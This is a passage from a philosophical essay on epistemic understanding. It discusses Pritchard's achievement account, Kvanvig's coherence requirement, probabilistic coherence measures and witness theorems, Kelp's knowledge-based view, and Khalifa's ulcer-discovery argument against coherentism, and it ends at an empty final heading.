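Pritchard explains his verdicts by claiming that understanding is an achievement, which he defines as a success due to the person's ability. Gordon (2008), in *The Key Characteristics of Understanding and the Nature of its Value*, recounts Pritchard's example of an archer who picks a target and hits it through skill. Unknown to her, force fields protect all the other targets and would have deflected her arrow. She was lucky to pick that one, but the hit is still her achievement. If instead one gust of wind had blown her arrow off course and another had blown it back, her skill would not explain the hit. So achievement is compatible with environmental luck but not with Gettier luck, and if understanding is an achievement, the same is true of it.

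Carvalho (2018), in *Overcoming intellectualism about understanding and knowledge*, rejects the first half of this. He holds that people can exercise an ability only in its proper environment, so environmental luck rules out achievement too. Whether this applies to the archer depends on how much of the range counts as her environment. Nothing was wrong with the target she aimed at or the air in front of it, and it would be strange if she had to share credit for her shot with whoever left the other targets unprotected.

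The theory also offers a reason to care about understanding. In *Achievements, Luck and Value*, Pritchard points out that we admire an Olympic champion who beats a strong field more than one who wins because all her rivals are injured, though both get the gold medal. He concludes that achievements have final value, meaning they are worth having for their own sake. If understanding is always an achievement, it has final value too. He thinks knowledge often lacks final value, because a person can know something merely by being told, and then most of the credit belongs to the speaker.

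This argument may explain only why it is valuable to *come* to understand something. Winning a race is an achievement, but the winner doesn't win it again each day she owns the medal. Pritchard would need to say that a person who understands keeps succeeding through her ability, as a climber does while holding on to a ledge. This is more plausible when the person is using her understanding than when she is asleep.

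### Easy understanding

Some successes that are due to ability, such as buttoning a shirt, do not seem worth having for their own sake. Pritchard therefore claims that understanding is a strong achievement, meaning a success that either overcomes a significant obstacle or draws on significant ability.

Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, reject this claim for understanding-why. Suppose your tumble-dryer won't start, and you see that it is unplugged. You now understand why it won't start, but you have overcome no significant obstacle and used no impressive ability. Pritchard could reply that you drew on considerable background knowledge about plugs and electricity. But nearly every adult has that knowledge, and if using it counts as a significant ability, it is hard to see which abilities would not count. Insa Lawler also argues that some understanding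 is easy.

Carter and Gordon conclude that the special value belongs to objectual understanding of wide subject matters, which requires grasping the relations among many propositions. This fits the examples better, since nobody comes to understand a subject like thermodynamics at a glance. Their conclusion also means giving up Pritchard's claim that all understanding has final value.

### Being told

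If people can gain understanding simply by being told something, Pritchard faces the problem he raised for knowledge. Some philosophers deny that they can. Myles Burnyeat wrote that expressing one's understanding doesn't normally pass it on to a listener in the way expressing one's knowledge can. Zagzebski thinks each person has to grasp things for herself, and Hills thinks understanding is an ability, which a speaker can't pass on just by saying something. Hills also uses this to explain why it seems odd to settle whether eating meat is wrong by asking someone else. A person might learn the right answer that way, but she wouldn't understand why it was right.

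The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies. If you arrive late and say "traffic", the person waiting seems to understand at once why you are late. She relies on already knowing how traffic delays people, but given that background, understanding seems to pass to her as easily as knowledge would. In reply to Zagzebski, Allan Hazlett points out that nobody else can do a person's believing for her either, yet people gain knowledge from one another all the time.

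Pritchard's own example makes it difficult for him to side with Burnyeat, because the owner of the burning house is also told the cause, by a firefighter. The owner does contribute an idea of how faulty wiring could start a fire, which a young child might lack. But he had that idea before he spoke to anyone, and the firefighter found the cause. If the owner's contribution is enough to make his understanding an achievement, then achievements are easy to attain, and it is doubtful that they all have final value. If it isn't enough, then either he doesn't understand why his house is burning or understanding isn't always an achievement.

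Pritchard's view is more convincing in an example that Carvalho discusses. Kate, a trained chemist, finds through controlled experiments that oxygen reacts with a certain substance, and she can explain why. Her instrument could easily have malfunctioned but didn't. She is lucky in much the same way as the archer, but she owes her understanding mainly to her own ability.

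## Kvanvig's coherence requirement

Kvanvig thinks understanding depends mostly on how a person has put her information together, so he can say that a lucky reader understands the Comanche. Khalifa's *Must Understanding Be Coherent?* quotes Kvanvig's central claim that understanding requires grasping "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships in a large and comprehensive body of information". Someone who understands a house fire, for example, has true information about wires and smoke and sees which pieces explain others and which make others likely.

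### The grasp and the connections

The requirement has a subjective part, the grasping, and an objective part, the connections themselves. The student who memorized her thermodynamics textbook lacks the grasp, because she doesn't see how its sentences about gases support one another. A football fan who thinks his lucky socks won the match lacks the connection, though he feels that he sees one. In *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit*, DePaul and Grimm (2007) explain that for Kvanvig a grasp succeeds only if the connection exists, whether logical, probabilistic or of some other kind.

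Kvanvig also requires the information to be true, at least in its central parts. Riggs, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, a review of Kvanvig's book, treats truth as the objective side of the account. But a person can have true beliefs that support one another and still miss the explanation. Suppose a house with faulty wiring burned down, and faulty wiring often starts fires. These truths fit together well, but if a leaking gas pipe started the fire, someone who blames the wiring on the basis of them doesn't understand why the house burned down. Kvanvig therefore needs the explanatory connection to actually hold, and DePaul and Grimm read him as requiring this.

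### BonJour's five criteria

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding, Kvanvig says the connections are of the kind that coherentists such as Laurence BonJour have described. Coherentists hold that a person's beliefs are justified by fitting together. Their rivals, foundationalists, hold that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces several attempts to say what this fit consists in. In 1934 A. C. Ewing proposed that a coherent set is consistent and that each member follows logically from the rest. Hardly any everyday beliefs meet this standard. In 1946 C. I. Lewis required only that the rest make each member more probable. BonJour's account, from 1985, has five criteria. To see how they work, suppose that the owner of a burned house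 believes four things:

- The wiring in the kitchen wall was faulty.
- Faulty wiring can overheat and set a wall alight.
- The fire started in the kitchen wall.
- The kitchen lights had flickered all week.

BonJour's criteria apply to her beliefs as follows.

1. A coherent system must be logically consistent. Hers would fail if she also believed that every wire in the house was sound.
2. A system is more coherent the more probabilistically consistent it is. She would do badly here if she also believed that wiring of that age is almost never faulty. This doesn't contradict her belief that her own wiring was faulty, but it makes that belief unlikely.
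3. Coherence increases with the number and strength of the inferences that connect the beliefs. She can infer from the flickering lights that the wiring was probably faulty, and from the faulty wiring that a fire in that wall was a real danger.
4. Coherence decreases if the system splits into groups that have little to do with one another. Suppose she also has several beliefs about her tomatoes, which froze the same week. If she learns that the greenhouse heater ran off the kitchen circuit, the two groups join up, because the bad wiring now helps to explain the frozen tomatoes.
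5. Coherence decreases with unexplained anomalies. She remembers a smell of petrol in the garage, and nothing she believes accounts for it. If she then recalls spilling some while filling the lawnmower, the anomaly disappears.

BonJour says little about how to combine these criteria when one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies. His third criterion also favours large systems. Four beliefs form 6 pairs, while forty form 780, so the larger system will usually contain more connections. The encyclopedia suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs. This only partly solves the problem, because if every pair were connected, the four-belief system would have 1.5 connections per belief and the forty-belief system would have 19.5.

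Size is less of a problem for Kvanvig than for someone who wants to know which beliefs are justified, because a person who sees how forty facts about a fire fit together seems to understand it better than a person who sees how four do.

### Measuring coherence

Other philosophers have tried to measure coherence with a single number. Tomoji Shogenji proposed the following measure in 1999:

C(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

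The denominator is the probability that A and B would both be true if they were independent. A score of 1 therefore means that neither claim affects the probability of the other. A score above 1 means that each makes the other more likely, and a score below 1, less likely.

Let A be the claim that the wiring was faulty and B the claim that the lights flickered. An insurer who hasn't yet seen the house might assign a probability of 0.2 to each and 0.15 to both being true. The score is then 0.15 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.04 = 3.75. Learning that the lights flickered would therefore make faulty wiring 3.75 times as probable, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.75.

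Suppose a neighbour invents a story in which a man with a grudge broke into the house and somebody poured petrol on the kitchen floor. The insurer might also give each of these claims a probability of 0.2, and 0.15 to both being true. The story then scores 3.75, the same as the true report about the wiring and the lights, although both its claims are false. The formula uses only the claims' probabilities, which don't depend on which claims turned out to be true. If a more skilful liar made the break-in and the petrol fit together so well that the insurer gave 0.18 to both being true, the story would score 4.5, higher than the true report.

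Shogenji's measure also omits explanation, which Kvanvig cares about. A high score shows that two claims support each other, but it doesn't show that there is an explanation to grasp. Flickering lights and a fuse that keeps blowing might have exactly the probabilities in the first example, but neither explains the other, because faulty wiring explains both.

David Glass and Erik Olsson proposed a different measure, which divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is. For the wiring and the lights, this is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. Two witnesses who say exactly the same thing always score 1 on this measure, whereas on Shogenji's they score higher the less likely their claim was to begin with. Olsson has suggested that his measure captures how much people agree, and that Shogenji's captures how striking their agreement is.

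### Coherence as a guide to truth

The arson story illustrates two old objections to coherentism. According to the isolation objection, coherence is only a relation among beliefs, so it gives no reason to think that the beliefs match anything outside them. According to the alternative systems objection, for any coherent system of beliefs there could be an equally coherent one that is incompatible with it. If coherence were enough for justification, a person would be justified in believing whichever one she held.

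Most coherentists answer by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, such as the belief that there is smoke in the room. BonJour called these "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes that even in 1985 he didn't think coherence was sufficient for justification. But he disagreed with Lewis about whether such beliefs need credibility of their own before coherence can help justify them.

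Both philosophers discussed witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis thought their agreement counts for something only if each witness has at least a little credibility. BonJour thought agreement could be enough without it. In 2002 Olsson proved that Lewis was right, given two assumptions:

- The witnesses are independent, in the sense that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report tells us nothing about what the other will say.
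- Neither report, taken alone, changes the probability of the claim.

A report supports a claim only if the witness is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. If the ratio of the first likelihood to the second is 1 for each witness, the ratio for the pair is 1 × 1 = 1, and their agreement doesn't support the claim. If the ratio is 3 for each, it is 9 for the pair, and a claim that starts with a probability of 0.2 rises to about 0.43 after one report and about 0.69 after two. Coherence can therefore add to existing credibility but can't create it. Michael Huemer, who first argued for this conclusion in 1997, has since changed his mind because he thinks Olsson's assumptions don't properly capture independence and lack of credibility.

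Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherent reports are more likely to be true. This holds even when the witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and we compare only groups of equally reliable witnesses. The proofs assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses say.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Two neighbours independently say that the wiring caused a fire. Each either knows the cause and reports it or picks one of the possible causes at random. All the causes are equally likely beforehand. The table gives the probability that the neighbours are right.

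| Chance that each neighbour knows the cause | Ten possible causes (Shogenji score 10) | Two possible causes (Shogenji score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

To get the 0.33, suppose there are ten equally likely causes, and each neighbour has a 0.1 chance of knowing the right one and otherwise guesses at random. If the wiring was the cause, each names it with probability 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19. If it wasn't, each names it with probability 0.9/10 = 0.09. The chance that the wiring was the cause and both name it is 0.1 × 0.19² = 0.00361. The chance that it wasn't the cause but both name it is 0.9 × 0.09² = 0.00729. The first is about 33% of the total.

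The neighbours' agreement is more striking when there were ten causes to choose from. If they are fairly well informed, it is also slightly more likely to be correct. But if they are mostly guessing, it is much less likely to be correct, because the wiring was a less likely cause to begin with. Any measure that ranks one agreement above the other will rank them the same way in both rows, so its ranking will be wrong in one row.

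The Glass-Olsson measure avoids this difficulty by giving both agreements a score of 1, so Olsson's theorem covers only measures that score such cases differently. Bovens and Hartmann's proof covers the other measures. It compares two sets of three claims, with the same starting probability and equally reliable witnesses for each set. Which set is more likely to be true still depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

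Despite these theorems, coherence can still be useful as a sign of truth. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the set that was more coherent by almost all the established measures of coherence was usually the more probable one. Other philosophers have argued that a fair comparison should hold more things fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if they hold enough fixed, coherence will indicate truth by definition.

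### What the truth requirement fixes

Kvanvig can accept all of these results. He separately requires that a person's beliefs be true, so he doesn't treat coherence as a reason to think that they are. The truth requirement rules out the arson story and at least one of any two incompatible accounts of the fire, however coherent both are. Riggs seems right to say that this requirement weakens some of the traditional worries about coherence.

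The truth requirement makes BonJour's first criterion, consistency, mostly redundant, since true beliefs can't contradict one another. Consistency matters only for the false beliefs that Kvanvig allows about peripheral parts of a subject. His coherence requirement therefore mainly adds that the beliefs be connected to one another.

The results do matter for Kvanvig's other requirement, that a person's grasp fit her evidence. If fitting her evidence just means cohering with her other beliefs, she may meet this requirement without having much reason to think she is right. The theorems also explain why she can't confirm that she understands just by noticing how well her beliefs cohere.

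A truth requirement also doesn't answer every version of the isolation objection. Coherent beliefs might be true and still have no connection to the world they describe. Riggs reports that Kvanvig discusses Swampman, a creature that comes into existence by chance when lightning strikes a cloud of swamp gas, and that happens to have true information and a grasp of how it fits together. Kvanvig thinks Swampman understands the subject, even though nothing in the world has ever influenced his beliefs about it. People who object to isolation because of the risk of error can accept this, but it conflicts with the view that understanding something requires some contact with it.

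### Whether understanding is worth more than its parts

Kvanvig wants an account this simple because of a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. The puzzle is why knowledge is worth more than true belief, given that a traveller with a true belief about which road leads to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, Kvanvig broadens the question to whether knowledge is worth more than its parts.

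Kvanvig argues that knowledge has no value beyond that of its parts. A true belief is worth having, but it is no better for having come from a reliable source, just as a good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Kvanvig allows that a true belief does gain value from intellectual virtue, and from a justification that the person can appreciate from the inside, which shows that she was aiming at the truth. But Gettier cases show that a person can have all of these and still lack knowledge, so an account of knowledge needs a further condition to exclude luck. Kvanvig thinks that the better such a condition handles the examples, the more complicated and arbitrary it becomes, and the harder it is to see why anyone should want to satisfy it.

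If understanding is compatible with luck, it needs no such condition. It consists mainly of truth and a grasp of how things fit together, and Kvanvig thinks both are valuable. Unlike reliability, grasping these connections still seems to add value once a person has the truth. The memorizing student would be better off if she saw how her beliefs about gases were connected, even though all of them are true.

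DePaul and Grimm object first to the way Kvanvig frames the puzzle. Socrates asked only why knowledge is better than true belief. He didn't claim that every part of knowledge adds value, and it isn't clear that anyone believed this. Belief is one part of knowledge, for example, but there is usually nothing good about a randomly chosen person believing a randomly chosen statement.

DePaul and Grimm also criticize Kvanvig's inference that the further condition lacks value because it is ugly. Kvanvig seems to assume that if knowledge is good, things that fit a correct analysis of knowledge will also strike us as good. They compare this to G. E. Moore's argument that no natural property can define "good", because we can always sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Philosophers have long thought that Moore's argument fails, since a correct definition needn't be obvious. Similarly,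 someone can love the taste of vanilla and find nothing appealing in a description of the molecule that produces it.

DePaul and Grimm's last objection is that understanding isn't compatible with luck. Their example is similar to Grimm's story of Albert and the broken vase. A reporter makes up his World Cup coverage, and happens to be right that the United States scored the winning goal because the Italian goalkeeper slipped in the mud. DePaul and Grimm deny that a reader who trusts the report understands why the United States scored. If they are right, an account of understanding needs a complicated condition to exclude luck, just as an account of knowledge does. By Kvanvig's reasoning, understanding, like knowledge, would then be worth no more than its parts.

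The objection about analysis is the most damaging because it does not depend on one's view of lucky readers. If it succeeds, Kvanvig has not shown that knowledge is worth no more than its parts. He can still say that grasping connections is valuable, but he needs to explain why.

DePaul and Grimm compare inquiry to ski jumping, where jumpers earn points for style as well as distance, so the longest jump doesn't always win. Inquiry might similarly have goals besides truth. They use the comparison to defend the value of justification, and Kvanvig rejects that view because he thinks inquiry aims only at truth. But the comparison could help Kvanvig, because it would suit his own account of understanding, with the grasp of connections in the place of style.

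### Well-connected knowledge

Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, agrees with Kvanvig that connections matter, but thinks they must hold between things a person knows. To have the best possible understanding of a phenomenon, she would need to know every fact about it and also base her beliefs on one another in a way that reflects her knowledge of which facts explain or support others.

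Kelp therefore identifies the best possible understanding of a phenomenon with complete and maximally well-connected knowledge of it. The closer a person comes to this ideal, the better she understands the phenomenon. How close she must come before we can truly say that she "understands" it depends on the context. Teachers discussing an exam may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, but nobody would say so while choosing a professor of biology.

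Kelp compares three people to show why knowledge matters:

- A famous biologist has complete and well-connected knowledge of some phenomenon.
- Another biologist has done careful research and knows part of what the first one knows.
- The founder of a sect has made up a theory of the phenomenon, along with the data to support it, out of superstition and self-interest. By an incredible coincidence, he believes exactly what the second biologist believes.

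Kelp thinks the second biologist understands the phenomenon better than the founder does. But he takes Kvanvig to hold that a person's degree of understanding depends on how coherent and informative her beliefs are. Since the founder and the second biologist have the same beliefs, on this view they would understand the phenomenon equally well. Kelp argues that understanding gives a person access to a phenomenon, and that made-up beliefs can't do this because nothing connects them to it.

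In another case, a sect founder happens to make up everything the famous biologist believes. Kvanvig would have to say that the founder understands the phenomenon better than the careful researcher. Kelp finds this especially hard to accept, although he grants that his own account isn't yet detailed enough to rank the founder and the researcher.

Kvanvig requires a person's grasp to fit their evidence, as well as to be coherent and true. The founder has no real evidence, so Kvanvig can deny that he understands. Kelp could answer by replacing the founder with a sincere follower who has good reason to trust him. The follower's beliefs do fit her evidence, and Kvanvig would presumably say that she understands as well as the second biologist. Her case then closely resembles the World Cup reader's, and it will persuade mainly those who already think that this kind of luck rules out understanding.

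Kelp's account also has a gap, because he doesn't say in general how to measure the distance from complete knowledge. He offers only a test that ranks some pairs of people. One person understands a phenomenon better than another if she has all of the other's beliefs about it, knows everything the other knows and more, and has connected her knowledge in at least all the same ways. The test doesn't rank two historians if one knows more about how the Comanche traded and the other knows more about how they fought.

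The test also takes no account of false beliefs. Suppose two people know the same things about the Comanche, and one of them then learns one more fact and picks up a hundred false beliefs. As Kelp states the test, she now understands the Comanche better than the other person does. Kelp could require the person who understands better to have no extra false beliefs, but the test would then rank even fewer people.

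## Khalifa's case that coherence adds nothing

Kvanvig and Kelp both treat seeing connections as part of what understanding is. Khalifa agrees that people who understand something usually see many connections, but he thinks they see them because they have worked out which explanation is correct, so a separate requirement of coherence would add nothing. The argument is part of a larger project, set out in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (Khalifa 2017), to defend a revised form of the old view that to understand something is to know an explanation of it.

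Khalifa's main example is the discovery that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers. The philosopher Paul Thagard had already used this case to argue that scientists accept theories for their coherence, so it should suit coherentists.

### From acid to bacteria

Peptic ulcers are sores in the stomach or in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. In the early 1980s most specialists thought that excess stomach acid caused them. Thagard (1997) describes their reasons in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*. People with more acid were more likely to have ulcers, and drugs that reduce acid healed them. But the ulcers often came back, and nobody knew why some people had so much acid.

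In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, saw spiral bacteria in a stomach sample. He and a colleague, Barry Marshall, later studied 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. They suggested that the bacteria might cause the ulcers. Most doctors believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and one researcher who heard Marshall speak in 1983 thought he was a madman. But the bacteria burrow under the stomach's mucous layer and make an enzyme that helps neutralize the acid.

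Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer. He and his colleagues got stronger evidence from a treatment trial with 100 patients who had the bacteria and a duodenal ulcer. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of those who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer did. Critics suspected that bismuth, which patients in such trials often took, was healing the ulcers in some way other than killing the bacteria. Austrian researchers then ran a trial without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and in 2% of those who also took antibiotics.

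### Thagard's seven principles

Thagard argues that most researchers rejected the bacterial theory in 1983, and accepted it by 1995, because each time they settled on the most coherent set of beliefs. His theory of coherence has seven principles, which Dammann, Poston and Thagard, in *How do medical researchers make causal inferences?*, apply to several other diseases:

1. **Symmetry.** If one proposition coheres with another, the other coheres with it equally.
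2. **Explanation.** A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that together explain something cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the less coherence there is.
3. **Analogy.** Similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence cohere.
4. **Data priority.** Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. **Contradiction.** Contradictory propositions are incoherent with each other.
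6. **Competition.** Two hypotheses that explain the same thing are incoherent with each other, unless one explains the other or they explain something together.
7. **Acceptance.** Whether a proposition is acceptable depends on how well it coheres with the others.

These principles create links between propositions. A person satisfies a positive link by accepting both propositions or rejecting both, and a negative link by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent choice is the one that satisfies the most links, if all links count equally.

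In a simplified version of the ulcer case, a doctor in 1983 accepts that some people have ulcers, that acid-reducing drugs heal them, and that bacteria cannot live in the stomach. The acid hypothesis explains the ulcers and the healing, which makes two positive links. The bacterial hypothesis explains the ulcers but contradicts the belief about the stomach. The two hypotheses also compete, so there are five links in all.

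By 1995 the doctor has given up the belief about the stomach. She has learned that ulcer patients usually carry the bacteria and that ulcers seldom return once antibiotics have removed the bacteria. The bacterial hypothesis explains both facts. Researchers also now think that infection increases acid. If it does, the bacterial hypothesis explains the excess acid, so the two hypotheses stop competing and support each other. There are now six links, all positive.

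| Hypotheses the doctor accepts | Links satisfied in 1983 (of 5) | Links satisfied in 1995 (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Acid only | 4 | 2 |
| Bacteria only | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 6 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Thagard's own networks are larger. He reports that his computer program, ECHO, rejected the bacterial hypothesis when given the earlier links and accepted it when given the later ones. ECHO gives each proposition a number that starts at zero. Positive links push the numbers of two propositions in the same direction, and negative links push them apart. The program repeats this until the numbers settle, then accepts every proposition whose number is above zero.

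### The Connection Argument

Suppose two people correctly believe that bacteria explain why some people have ulcers. According to the coherentist thesis that Khalifa attacks, the one whose belief is more central to a more coherent system of beliefs better understands why people have ulcers, other things being equal. Someone who holds this thesis can still accept that some understanding requires no coherence and that understanding can improve in other ways.

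Khalifa has not found an explicit argument for this thesis, so he constructs one for his opponents, which he calls the Connection Argument:

1. Other things being equal, a person who grasps more connections between a fact and other relevant propositions understands better why it is a fact.
2. The coherentist thesis is the best explanation of this.
3. So the coherentist thesis is probably true.

He grants the first premise, which is hard to deny. In *Can Probabilistic Coherence be a Measure of Understanding?*, Gijsbers (2015) supports it with Peter Kosso's example of an "Omniscienter", who knows every particular fact about the universe but sees no connections between them, and so understands nothing.

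Khalifa rejects the second premise because he thinks another thesis explains the first one better. He holds that, other things being equal, the person whose belief more closely resembles scientific knowledge has the better understanding. Scientists typically come to know an explanation by considering the plausible candidates, comparing them against the evidence, and believing or disbelieving them accordingly. The resulting belief must also be safe, meaning it could not easily have been false, given the candidates considered and the evidence used to rank them.

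Warren and Marshall's first study fits this description. They asked patients about diet, travel, drugs and contact with animals to look for other sources of gastritis or infection. A second pathologist examined 40 of the samples without knowing the first's results, and in 36 cases the two agreed on whether the patient had gastritis. The correlation between ulcers and bacteria had a p-value of 0.0002, which means that if there were no real association, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about twice in 10,000 studies.

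Khalifa takes such precautions as evidence that scientists want safe beliefs. But a low p-value makes only one kind of error unlikely. The bacteria might still have settled in stomachs that were already damaged, and Marshall and Warren acknowledged that their study could not prove cause and effect. The later trials did more to make the belief safe, because they showed what happened when doctors removed the bacteria.

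A researcher who follows this method will grasp many connections. Acid and bacteria would each explain ulcers, so she needs further evidence that favors one over the other, such as relapse rates. If she also considers stress, she will need more evidence and will see more connections. Khalifa concludes that understanding is only "quasi-coherent", meaning that it looks like coherence but we can account for it without a coherence theory of justification. Even a foundationalist could accept everything in his account. He also finds foundationalism in Thagard's principle of data priority, which gives observations some acceptability of their own.

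### Betty and three people who understand less

So far the two theses have tied. To break the tie, Khalifa describes four people who all correctly believe that bacteria explain ulcers:

- **Andy** has asked a huge number of independent experts. They all told him that bacteria are the explanation, but none of them mentioned any evidence, and he has no idea what it might be.
- **Betty** has asked nobody. She has considered all the viable explanations and studied enough experiments to decide between them, and her belief is safe.
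- **Charlie** has asked as many people as Andy, but they are all frauds. Each of them cites the same experiment, which never took place and which they all happened to invent independently.
- **Doug** has studied as many experiments as Betty, but he misunderstands experimental design. His errors happen to cancel out for this set of experiments. With one more or one fewer, he would have reached a false conclusion.

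| | How coherent the beliefs are | Has compared explanations | Belief is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy | More than Betty's | No | Yes |
| Betty | | Yes | Yes |
| Charlie | At least as much as Andy's | No | No |
| Doug | As much as Betty's | Yes | No |

Khalifa thinks Betty understands ulcers better than any of the others. Andy's case tests whether much agreement can make up for not having compared explanations. Charlie's case suggests that an invented result can add to coherence without adding to understanding. Doug differs from Betty only in the safety of his belief.

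Doug's case will not persuade everyone. Kvanvig thinks understanding is compatible with luck, so he could say that Doug understands ulcers as well as Betty does. He could also account for Charlie's case without appealing to safety, because Charlie has a false belief about the main evidence.

A more general problem is that the coherentist thesis applies only when other things are equal. They are not equal between Andy and Betty, because she knows the evidence and he doesn't, so a coherentist can agree that Betty understands more. These cases show that coherence isn't all that matters, which is compatible with the thesis. To show that it doesn't matter at all, Khalifa needs two people who differ only in coherence.

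### Redundant or extravagant

Khalifa compares Betty with Eberhard, who has exactly the same scientific knowledge of ulcers. Both speak English, but Eberhard also speaks German, so he can infer a German statement about ulcers from each English one. By BonJour's criteria, inferential connections increase coherence, so Eberhard's beliefs are more coherent than Betty's. But speaking German doesn't help him understand ulcers.

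Khalifa uses Eberhard to illustrate a dilemma for anyone adding a coherence requirement to his account. If scientists already use the proposed kind of coherence when they evaluate explanations, the requirement is redundant. If they don't, it is extravagant, because it demands something that doesn't improve understanding.

A coherentist could answer that Eberhard's extra connections aren't real. Gijsbers argues that measuring understanding by coherence requires first breaking beliefs into their component parts and removing duplicates. Eberhard's German beliefs would presumably be removed as duplicates, leaving him with no more connections than Betty. This correction is reasonable, and it doesn't obviously depend on how scientists work, since it only requires counting each belief once, however many ways a person can express it.

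But Gijsbers finds a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose we are certain that a magnetic field would deflect all and only moving charged objects. If we know that an object is moving and charged, we understand why the field would deflect it. If we know only that the field would deflect it, we can infer that it is moving and charged, but we don't understand why it is moving and charged. Probabilistic measures of coherence treat the two facts alike. Similarly, an infection helps us understand an ulcer much more than the ulcer helps us understand the infection. Gijsbers thinks a coherence theory would need several additions to handle such cases, and he wonders whether the result would still be a coherence theory. He suggests that coherence may capture one part of what we mean by understanding.

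### Counting words in ulcer papers

Khalifa also applies his dilemma to Thagard's principles. He regards explanation, data priority, contradiction and competition as redundant, because scientists already consider these when they compare explanations. Symmetry and acceptance describe how coherence works, so they matter only if understanding requires coherence. This leaves analogy and the preference for explanations that need fewer hypotheses.

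To find out whether these two played any part in the ulcer case, he searched the 27 papers by ulcer researchers that Thagard had cited. The table shows some of his results.

| Search term | Occurrences | Papers (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| "cohere" | 0 | 0 |
| "analog" | 4 | 3 |
| "simpl" | 14 | 7 |
| "explain" or "explanat" | 27 | 17 |
| "statistic" | 56 | 14 |
| "similar" | 64 | 24 |
| "p =" or "p <" | 96 | 12 |
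| "differ" | 154 | 22 |
| "test" | 217 | 25 |

The researchers described treatments and diagnostic tests as simple, or used "simply" to mean "merely", but Khalifa found no praise for an explanation's simplicity. He concludes that researchers could advance our understanding of ulcers through experiments and statistics while hardly mentioning simplicity or analogy.

Larger studies have found a similar pattern. In *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi searched publications in nine subjects for words such as "simple" and "consistent" near "model", "theory" or "hypothesis". Scientists mentioned such virtues less than 30% of the time when they discussed models, less than 20% for theories, and less than 15% for hypotheses. In *Epistemic Markers in the Scientific Discourse*, Malaterre and Léonard (2023) examined 73,771 biological and biomedical articles and found that words for testing,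 experiments and statistics were much more prominent than words for simplicity.

Word counts are weak evidence about how scientists reason. A researcher who reports that antibiotics stop ulcers from returning gives her readers a reason to think that the bacterial theory explains more than the acid theory, without having to say so. People often leave out what their readers will take for granted, so important virtues may go unmentioned, though Mizrahi thinks this would be surprising. The method would also count against Khalifa's account, which concerns the comparison of explanations, because words for explaining appear only about once per paper.

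Khalifa accepts that scientists might use simplicity and analogy implicitly. He replies that coherentists must show that scientific practice does presuppose these virtues, not just that it could. He places the burden of proof fairly, but this doesn't settle whether scientific practice presupposes them.

It is also doubtful that "test" supports Khalifa's case, because Dammann and colleagues count experiments as a source of coherence. On their view, a hypothesis about the cause of a disease gains coherence when it explains the result of an intervention. They match the principles of coherence to nine considerations that the epidemiologist Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for judging whether one thing causes another. Hill's list includes experiment, coherence and analogy. However, Khalifa says he found no citations suggesting that epidemiologists who recommend coherence influenced the ulcer researchers.

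### Objections that a person cannot answer

The last theory Khalifa considers comes from the epistemologist Keith Lehrer. According to Lehrer, a claim coheres with a person's system of beliefs, preferences and inferences if she can answer or neutralize every objection to it. She answers an objection if it is more reasonable for her to accept the claim than the objection. She neutralizes an objection by adding something to it so that it no longer counts against the claim. For instance, the acidity of the stomach counts against the bacterial theory, but not once we add that the bacteria can counteract acid.

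Khalifa regards most of this as redundant, since scientists already deal with objections when they compare explanations. The part that goes further is Lehrer's definition of how reasonable it is to accept a claim p:

r(p) = P(p) × (value of accepting p if it is true) + P(not p) × (value of accepting p if it is false)

The second value is negative, and its size depends on how much the person minds being wrong. Suppose Betty gives the bacterial theory a probability of 0.9 and the objection that Warren's samples were contaminated a probability of 0.1. She values accepting a truth at 1 and accepting a falsehood at −1. The theory then scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the objection scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Because the theory scores higher, she can answer the objection. Fred is like Betty, except that he has a morbid fear of accepting a false explanation of ulcers and values doing so at −20. For him the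 theory scores 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which is lower than the objection's −0.8, so he cannot answer the objection.

If neither of them can neutralize the objection, the theory coheres with Betty's system but not with Fred's. Khalifa finds it implausible that Fred therefore understands ulcers less well, since the two have the same information and evidence. (In Khalifa's version, the objection doesn't arise for Betty. A fixed penalty can't produce that result on Lehrer's formula, but it can affect whether a person can answer an objection, which is enough for the argument.) The case is convincing against Lehrer's definition, but it doesn't affect coherentists who, like Thagard, leave a person's fear of error out of their account.

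### What a coherentist can still say

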